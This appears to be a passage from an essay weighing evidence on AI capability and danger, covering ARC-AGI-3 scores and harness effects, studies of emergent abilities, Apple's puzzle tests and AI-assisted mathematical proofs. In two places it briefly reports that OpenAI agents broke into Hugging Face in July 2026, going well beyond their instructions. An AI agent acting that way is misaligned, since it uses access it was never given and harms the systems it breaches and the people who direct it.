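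The score depends on how many actions the AI takes to finish each level. If the median successful human takes h actions and the AI takes a, the AI scores (h/a)², capped slightly above human performance. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. An AI that finishes only the first three, taking twice as many actions as the human on each, scores 6/15 × 1/4, or 10 per cent, so a score of 10 per cent doesn't mean that the AI wins one game in ten.

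The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the games that at least two of them could finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

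### The scores since 2020

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Competition entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
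| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Competition entries are small, purpose-built systems that must run on limited hardware, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the big commercial models. The March 2026 figure also depends on the scoring rule. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37 per cent at launch, when the human baseline was the second-best of ten players. The foundation later changed the baseline to the median player, which raised the best score to 0.50 per cent.

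Models took about five years to master the first version of the test and little more than one to master the second. On the third, the top score rose from below 1 per cent to nearly 100 in six months, with most of the rise in the last two or three. Alberto reports in the newsletter *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent in the spring and that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 then took the record with 1.5 per cent. He called Sol's 7.8 per cent both scandalously good and scandalously bad, and guessed that models would saturate the test by the end of the year. They did so slightly sooner.

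According to thezvi's *AI #197*, GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model by early December. A newer model could hardly improve on 99.9 per cent, but it could still beat 62.7 on the Standard harness.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost of the September runs as $26,098 for the score of 62.7 per cent and $18,817 for 99.9. The set has 55 games, so this comes to about $475 and $342 a game. The human testers received $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or just under $18 per completed game. Even in its cheaper run, then, Astra cost some 19 times as much as a person. (ARC Prize also prices the electricity a human brain uses at less than a tenth of a cent per game, but a fair comparison would be with Astra's electricity, not with what OpenAI charges for the model.)

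*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the earlier tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it cost to achieve, at least for anyone who thinks of intelligence as efficiency.

### Why Astra has two scores

To play an ARC-AGI-3 game as an agent, a model runs in a loop managed by a program that researchers call a harness. The harness shows the model each new frame, passes its move to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can see on its next turn.

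In July, OpenAI objected to the harness behind the official scores. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI ran the public games with the reasoning kept and older material summarised, a method it calls compaction for the summarising step. Sol's score on those games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced roughly a sixth as much text.

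Chollet largely accepted the complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that somebody has built for the test or that contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that are open to every customer, provided the tester reports the settings and the cost. (The headline's comparison is not sound, since Sol's 38.3 per cent was on the public games and Opus 5's score was on the private ones, which are harder.)

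ARC Prize therefore tested Astra in two ways. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's system keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises it when it gets too long. With reasoning effort set to "high", Astra scored 54.8 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. The 62.7 per cent figure comes from the "max" setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none". Memory seems to have mattered far more than extra reasoning at each move.

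The Next Web also corrected its own comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Those scores come from different harnesses, and the better comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8, which is still a very large gain.

The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models, but the adapter's figure seems more relevant for judging what a system can do, because people who use Astra for real work, including any who misuse it, will normally want it to remember what it was doing. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics attribute the record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. This doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the adapter, which gives the model a better memory but no advice about the games.

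In an earlier experiment, the foundation tested a harness with advice that a team at Duke University had built after seeing three of the public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. Most of the intelligence behind the 97.1 per cent came from the Duke team, and it did not carry over to unfamiliar games.

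### Did practice buy the scores?

In 2019, Chollet said that an ideal test of intelligence should be impossible to practise for, and should avoid tasks for which developers can generate new examples at will. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 no longer meet that standard. A company can ask a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of such puzzles, the model will have seen something at least somewhat similar to most of the private test puzzles.

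The foundation believes this has happened, whether by design or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it supplied grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's working still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code in the ARC files. This is strong evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC data, though it doesn't show how much of the score came from that. *PotARCin* (2026) starts from a related doubt about whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related tasks.

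ARC-AGI-3 is better protected because its 110 private games are deliberately unlike the 25 public ones, and the foundation tried to make each game different from the others and from existing video games. But companies can still train on games of the same general kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of the same genre. The results also support the complaint in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that Chollet's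 approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

It is unclear whether Astra's gains are as narrow. ARC Prize reports that with the adapter, at the "max" setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. This surprised the testers, who had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they could win. Astra also wrote compact notes on each game, recording where the objects were, what the controls did and which moves it planned. When it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through the maze, added rules for combat and patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

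That is a world model in LeCun's sense, though of a very simple world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of language models, found the result impressive, but he thinks the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

The comparison with people is based on the number of actions, which is a reasonable measure of E in Chollet's formula, the experience a player needs within the game. It does not measure P, the knowledge the player brings, and Astra may have brought a great deal of practice at similar games. It also leaves out the computing between moves, so an agent can consider thousands of possible moves before making one and still be scored for a single action. Chollet's main formula doesn't include computing either, so heavy use of it isn't cheating by his definition, although he mentions that efficiency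 could also be measured in time or energy.

Chollet's 2019 paper also advised against using such a test on AI systems with more prior knowledge than people have. On a strict reading, that rules out testing any large language model. In practice, low scores are probably more informative than high ones, because a model that fails despite its extra knowledge is very likely missing something, while one that succeeds may have learned quickly or may have needed to learn very little.

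### What Chollet and ARC Prize now claim

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people may look back on it as the moment AGI arrived. ARC Prize calls the model meaningful progress but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks. The organization is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves.

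Chollet's best-known verdict on language models dates from 2024, when he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years and that such models were a dead end. Afifi-Sabet reprinted this in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, and a reader could easily take it for a comment on Astra. The foundation's paper of April 2026, which lists Chollet as the designer of the test, takes a more qualified view. It accepts that models which reason at length before answering have some fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems, but argues that they have it only in fields where they already know a lot and a program can check their answers. The paper says that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way.

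This contrast seems overstated, since a good lawyer can't debug a compiler without a lot of study. But people can start in a new field with much less preparation than a model needs, and Astra's results on private games do not settle whether that gap has closed. Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's September post before publication, so its conclusion that the progress is real but short of AGI is probably close to his own view.

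### What this does to step 2, and why the scores say little about danger

The ARC results support step 2 as a general statement. Models trained on an enormous amount of text but without extended reasoning did badly on ARC-AGI-1, and the foundation's paper reports that the latest such models still did badly in March 2026. More data of the same kind did not fix this, but scores rose when developers trained models to reason and let them compute for longer on each problem.

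We can also no longer learn much from step 2 about the best current systems, because they are more than a large volume of data. The new scores may be partly due to practice on similar games, as a sceptic could object, and the Witness results make this more plausible for Opus 5. But that would still mean that in six months a company could train a model to beat human efficiency on private games it had never seen, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by learning.

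The sceptics' argument also depends on the claim that poor learners get stuck on unfamiliar problems. Astra's scores weaken that claim for small, closed worlds with fixed rules. They don't show how well Astra would do against people who change their defences during an attack, since nobody in an ARC game is trying to stop the player from learning.

Low scores on these tests are weak evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the same month that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The tests deliberately exclude language and specialist knowledge, so a model that is poor at unfamiliar games may still know a great deal about software. Sol's score was also low partly because of the test harness, which an attacker would have no reason to use.

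A high score need not be alarming either. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a puzzle-solving program with no neural network. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for about 1/300 of a cent per puzzle. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in 2025, though on a different set of puzzles. Unlike o3, AlexNot can't read an email or write malicious code.

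## The University of Bath study of emergent abilities

Kull and LeCun gave their opinions in interviews. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), by Lu, Bigoulaeva, Sachdeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, is the academic work that argues most directly that these models reason too weakly to be dangerous. The five researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments. Iryna Gurevych led the team from the Technical University of Darmstadt, but the paper is better known as the University of Bath study because Harish Tayyar Madabushi works there and has drawn the boldest conclusions from it.

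### The abilities that alarmed people

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Typically, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, and then do much better. Three-digit addition is a standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites earlier work in which a model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Wei's team listed 137 emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

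Developers had not trained the models specifically for any of these tasks. Nobody had tested every possible task, so nobody knew everything the models could do, and a larger model might be able to do more. Wei and colleagues warned that risks could emerge in the same way, including inadvertent deception in future models. If a model could learn to add without anyone intending it, perhaps a larger one would learn to scheme. Tayyar Madabushi (2025) writes in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* that this worry led to calls for a six-month pause in development and contributed to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

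### What was left without examples

Many of the reported abilities came from tests in which the prompt included a few solved examples. Lu's team wanted to know what models could do without in-context learning, so they had to remove the examples. They also had to avoid instruction tuning, the later training on many tasks phrased as instructions, because it might have a similar effect. The cleanest test therefore used a base model, which had only been through pre-training, with no examples in the prompt.

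The team tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Berti and colleagues report that, without examples, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. One exception tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can recall, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words, which requires only familiarity with language patterns.

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) illustrates the result with a puzzle that asks which of five books on a shelf is leftmost. The red book is to the right of the gray one, the black is to the left of the blue, the blue is to the left of the gray, and the purple is second from the right. The first three clues give the order black, blue, gray, red. Purple goes between gray and red, so the answer is black. A random guess would be right one time in five. A base model fails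 on puzzles like this when given only the question, but can solve them when also given a few worked examples. An instruction-tuned model can solve them from the question alone.

Lu's team argued that instruction-tuned models also use in-context learning, because their extra training allows an instruction to take the place of examples. Their evidence was that the tasks these models solved without examples overlapped heavily with the tasks base models solved with examples.

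In a follow-up, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tested this idea more carefully. Developers rarely reveal which tasks they used for instruction tuning, so the team tuned 90 models itself, with up to 13 billion weights, on tasks drawn from a known set of 37. A tuned model's scores correlated significantly with those of its base model when the base model was given examples. This is good evidence that most of the ability comes from pre-training. It is weaker evidence that both kinds of model solve the tasks in the same way, since two models with the same pre-training would probably do well on the same tasks even if they solved them differently.

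### From examples to "no existential threat"

The authors reason that in-context learning, memory and fluency account for what the models can do, and that in-context learning needs a person to show or tell the model what is wanted. They conclude that a model cannot acquire dangerous skills unprompted and so is no threat to humanity's existence. In his February 2025 post, Tayyar Madabushi wrote, "Overall, our research indicates that LLMs do not pose an existential threat", and added that there was no evidence that such a threat was imminent. He allowed that a completely different technology might pose one some day, but saw no sign that this was likely or even possible, which makes him more dismissive of step 5 than Kull.

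The University of Bath's press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), calls the models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". It says companies can keep deploying them without safety concerns, though people could still misuse them. In the same release, Gurevych is more cautious, saying the results do not mean that AI is no threat at all, only that the evidence does not support the supposed emergence of the complex thinking behind certain threats. The experiments support her claim much better than they support the headline.

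### Is in-context learning a lesser ability?

Picking up a task from a few examples is a substantial ability, though the word "just" in the study's title suggests that an ability matters less once in-context learning explains it. Bonial and colleagues gave a base model the text "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", and it answered 12, following the pattern of making each sum one too high. They also cite an experiment where models learned from a single definition that "winking at pringles" means indulging in frivolity, and then interpreted the phrase correctly in new sentences. In the puzzle about the books, the worked examples show what kind of answer to give, but the model still has to combine the four clues.

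In-context learning is also close to what Chollet means by intelligence, and his ARC-AGI-1 puzzles test it almost by definition. So the Bath explanation fits badly with step 2 of the sceptics' argument, because it implies that the models can learn new tasks from very little experience.

Bonial and colleagues argue more convincingly that this kind of learning doesn't reach far beyond the training data. They cite tests of arithmetic in base 9. In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62, but in base 9 it is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine and three left over. A person who understands carrying needs only a moment to adjust. The models did better than chance but clearly worse than in base 10. Bonial's team concludes that a prompt mainly selects which patterns from the training data the model will extend, so the model does badly where the data has few relevant patterns.

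This seems a plausible account of the models in those tests. How reassuring it is depends on what the training data covers, and the internet covers software thoroughly. The account also undermines the press release, because it implies that small changes to a prompt, such as new names for the characters in a story, can change a model's judgement, which makes the model hard to predict even if it reasons poorly.

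### Who gives the instructions?

A criminal can give a model the instructions it needs. The press release acknowledges this risk for fraud and fake news, but the experiments give no reason to limit it to those uses. They tested whether models could solve language and logic tasks with and without examples, not how much a model would help someone attack a power grid.

How much detail a model needs in its instructions also matters. Tayyar Madabushi advises users to state exactly what they want and to provide examples for all but the simplest tasks. That was sensible advice for the models he studied, but agents often get only a goal. In July, some of OpenAI's agents went well beyond their instructions when they broke into Hugging Face.

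The October 2026 version of the paper by Bonial and colleagues limits its claims to models that only process text. It excludes agents and models with tools on the grounds that feedback and extra computation can materially change what a system can do. This limit is reasonable for a scientific paper, but Tayyar Madabushi's February 2025 statement made no such exception, and people now worry most about agents.

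### Are the jumps real?

A separate argument against alarm is that emergence is an effect of the way researchers score the tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a paper for the NeurIPS conference in 2023, begin with a simple model of arithmetic. Suppose a language model with N weights gets each digit of an answer right with probability

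p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so that p rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. If the digits are independent, the probability of getting all L digits right is p^L. For a five-digit answer, equal steps in p have very unequal effects:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
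| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

When researchers count only perfect answers, they see almost no progress and then a leap, even though the number of wrong digits falls steadily. When Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3's sums by the number of wrong digits, the leap largely disappeared. With enough test questions, even the smallest models gave perfect answers more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* suggested that these findings might end worries about unpredictable models.

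In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei replies that all-or-nothing scores often measure what we want, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for a near miss. He adds that some jumps remain even with partial credit, such as in transcribing words from the phonetic alphabet. Berti and colleagues object to scoring arithmetic by the number of wrong digits at all. If a model answers 2724 instead of 9724 to 4237 + 5487, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

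Later work has not settled the matter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a score for multiple-choice questions should reflect how well a model tells right options from wrong ones, and finds that jumps persist on continuous scores that do this. Berti and colleagues, however, describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of several thousand public models, which found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. They also describe experiments from 2026 in which Zhao and colleagues trained small networks of the same size at least 200 times from different random starting points. Near the critical size, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not, and the share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. If large models behave like this, both sides are partly right, because the average trend is smooth but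 a company that trains its biggest model only once could still be surprised by what it can do.

The all-or-nothing score is often the right one for judging danger. If a cyberattack needs 20 steps and a model completes each with probability 0.9, the whole attack succeeds 12 per cent of the time. At 0.99, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. An agent that can notice and retry failed steps will do better in both cases. Smooth progress on the steps would give observers some warning, but only if they were measuring the steps, and the resulting ability would be no less dangerous for having developed gradually.

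The Bath explanation doesn't eliminate jumps in ability either. As Bonial and colleagues summarise it, in-context learning grows more powerful with scale until it reaches a critical point at which the model can solve a particular task. Unless somebody can predict which tasks come next, much of the original worry remains. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the debates about scores and in-context learning both miss the main point, which is that nobody can work out what a network will do from the simple arithmetic of its parts. In that sense, emergence seems real whether scores jump or rise smoothly.

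### Reasoning that developers train on purpose

The four model families in the 2024 study all date from 2023 or earlier. Berti and colleagues doubt that its findings still hold for newer models such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7 per cent on a test of PhD-level science questions. Conclusions about what language models can't do have gone out of date before. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the design of the network or its training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test with the same general design, but with three times as many weights and about eight times as much computation.

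Since then, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has changed how models come to reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that when examples in a prompt get a large base model to reason step by step, the reasoning is brittle and depends on the wording. It says that models trained by reinforcement learning reason in steps however the prompt is phrased. Their reasoning is therefore much harder to attribute to examples in the prompt.

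A defender of the Bath study can cite the Tsinghua finding that base models solve as many problems as their trained versions when given enough attempts. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) interprets this finding to mean that a reasoning model "remains bounded by its base model". Nvidia's longer training runs are evidence against such a limit, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the question unresolved. A limit would be reassuring only if it were low, and the Tsinghua experiment doesn't show that it is.

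Bonial and colleagues also argue that a model's success on a task it was trained for is no evidence of general reasoning. This is fair, but whether an ability is emergent now matters little. In 2022, people feared that dangerous skills would appear by accident as models grew. Companies now deliberately train models to write software and carry out long tasks, and much of that skill is also useful to an attacker. Lu's team may well be right that GPT-3 never developed reasoning by accident, but that is little evidence about a model trained to reason.

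Bonial and colleagues say their account would be incomplete if a model kept solving new problems when the context ruled out the patterns it knows from training. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the private ARC-AGI-3 games may be such a result, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it had practised on similar games. The researchers could also reply that their claim doesn't cover Astra because it played as an agent, but then their conclusion wouldn't cover many of the systems people now use for serious work.

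## Puzzles that models failed and theorems they proved

Ordinary exam questions are a poor test of whether a model can reason beyond its training data, because nobody outside the company that built it knows exactly what that data contains. Researchers can avoid this problem by making a familiar puzzle bigger than the worked examples on the internet, or by posing a mathematical question that nobody has answered. Models failed badly on the bigger puzzles in 2025, but in 2026 they helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades.

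### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known failure appeared in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which six Apple researchers published in June. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests because of contamination, the presence of test questions and answers in the training data. People did better on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, so the 2025 questions may have been easier. But the models did worse on the 2025 questions, possibly because the 2024 ones were in their training data.

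The team therefore chose four puzzles that it could enlarge step by step while the rules stayed the same:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checkers Jumping | Make n red and n blue counters in a row change places by sliding and jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | depends on n and the boat |
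| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given pattern | roughly proportional to n |

The Tower of Hanoi has a simple solution. To move n discs, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc to its destination, and then move the other n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, or 2^n − 1. Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Anyone who understands the rule can solve the puzzle at any size, given enough patience.

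The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, nearly always solved the tower with five discs but began to fail at eight.

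The models also wrote less working as the puzzles approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, though they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning, but acknowledged that puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning.

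### Were the puzzles a fair test?

Alex Lawsen replied the same month in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. He argued that the models had too little room to write out their answers, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

Lawsen's objection about the token limit is weak for the puzzle sizes at which Claude began to fail. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, the 255 moves for eight discs take about 2,600 tokens and the 1,023 moves for ten discs take about 10,000. The list would exceed the limit only at around 13 discs, and Claude was failing at eight. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a later Tower of Hanoi experiment with a 30,000-token limit. No answer reached the limit, and the researchers concluded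 that token limits were not the main problem. Lawsen could still argue that a model may give up early when it expects a very long answer, which would also explain the shorter working.

He was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat for three, nobody can get six or more pairs across under these rules, so failing those puzzles is not evidence about a model's reasoning. But Claude also failed with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves, and typically made its first illegal move after about four. The Apple team suspected that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the models' success depended more on how often they had seen a puzzle than on how hard it was, as the sceptics would predict.

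Lawsen's point about difficulty seems to me the strongest of the three, because a long list of easy moves mostly tests accuracy.

 *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) explains performance on the same puzzles partly by compounding errors, as with the multi-digit sums that a model had to get entirely right. If p is the chance of getting each move right, the chances of a perfect answer are:

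| Discs | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

A model that gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time would appear to collapse between five and eight discs, because larger puzzles take more moves. Accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation, because Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but fewer than 50 with twelve. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models tried to solve the puzzle in stages or through a dialogue between agents, but they still failed in the early stages once it was big enough.

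There are few results on these four puzzles for the leading models of late 2026. Such results have also become less important, because a model that can run code can print all 1,023 moves with a few lines, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its own route-finding program for a maze in ARC-AGI-3. It would still be interesting to know whether Astra can write out the moves unaided.

### From exam questions to open problems

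FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best model scored about 5 per cent when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 problems in September 2026, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

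Epoch's corrections dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, but they explain little of the rise in scores. Even if 42 per cent of the old Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58 per cent on them, not 5 per cent. The possibility that models had seen similar problems in training is harder to rule out, because somebody already knows the answer to every FrontierMath problem.

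An open problem has no known answer that could have leaked into a model's training data, provided that it really is open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI and Math State of the Art* reports that the model had found the solutions in ten existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list online, described the announcement as "a dramatic misrepresentation". He had called the problems open because he did not know of those papers.

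Seven months later, one of OpenAI's unreleased models produced a real result by disproving Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems that it said had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of the method in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. An early version of Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a version of each proof that a computer could check.

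Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. A company that publishes only its successes can make a model look much more reliable than it is. Epoch did report the failures in its test on 68 open Erdős problems. Astra solved only 2 (3 per cent) in the run with a fixed budget, though solving any problem on which mathematicians are stuck is an achievement.

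### How a computer checks a proof

Most of the new proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

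A checker of this kind solves the problem the models had in Apple's Tower of Hanoi test, where they got no feedback and a single wrong move spoiled the answer. If a checker catches each mistake at once, a model that is right 99 times in 100 needs on average about 1,033 attempts to complete 1,023 correct steps. Real proofs are much harder, because a valid step can lead nowhere. But checking each step helps explain how models that make mistakes can produce millions of lines of correct mathematics.

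Lean checks only that the code proves the statement written in it. A person still has to check that this is the statement mathematicians care about, and that any accompanying paper contains the same argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave Astra a flawed proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The flawed proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean proof did not confirm the original argument.

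### What mathematicians had checked by December 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that a smooth flow can break down this way, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official wording of the problem allows such a force.

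About 10,000 agents, running on an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra, found the proof some 88 hours after the company launched the first of them. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's researchers gave them considerable direction by assigning separate groups to prove and disprove the claim, moving agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, and passing useful ideas between groups. The performance is impressive, but the agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or nearly 100 billion words, which hardly suggests efficiency.

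Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) judged the proof by far the most important from an AI model to that date, if it held up. The Lean version passed, but that does not verify the argument in the 166-page paper, which Bastounis and his colleagues found to be different. One estimate in the paper, for example, assumes control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the nearest Lean result needs five. Bastounis and his colleagues accept that the theorem is correct and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they say it needs the same peer review as any other.

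According to The Next Web, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October. (Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* gives 719, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* gives 706 significant results.) Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Three weeks later, it claimed three more results, including half of another Millennium problem: a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound.

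OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the Yang–Mills proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November they said they were satisfied that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They published the code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they did not claim to fully understand.

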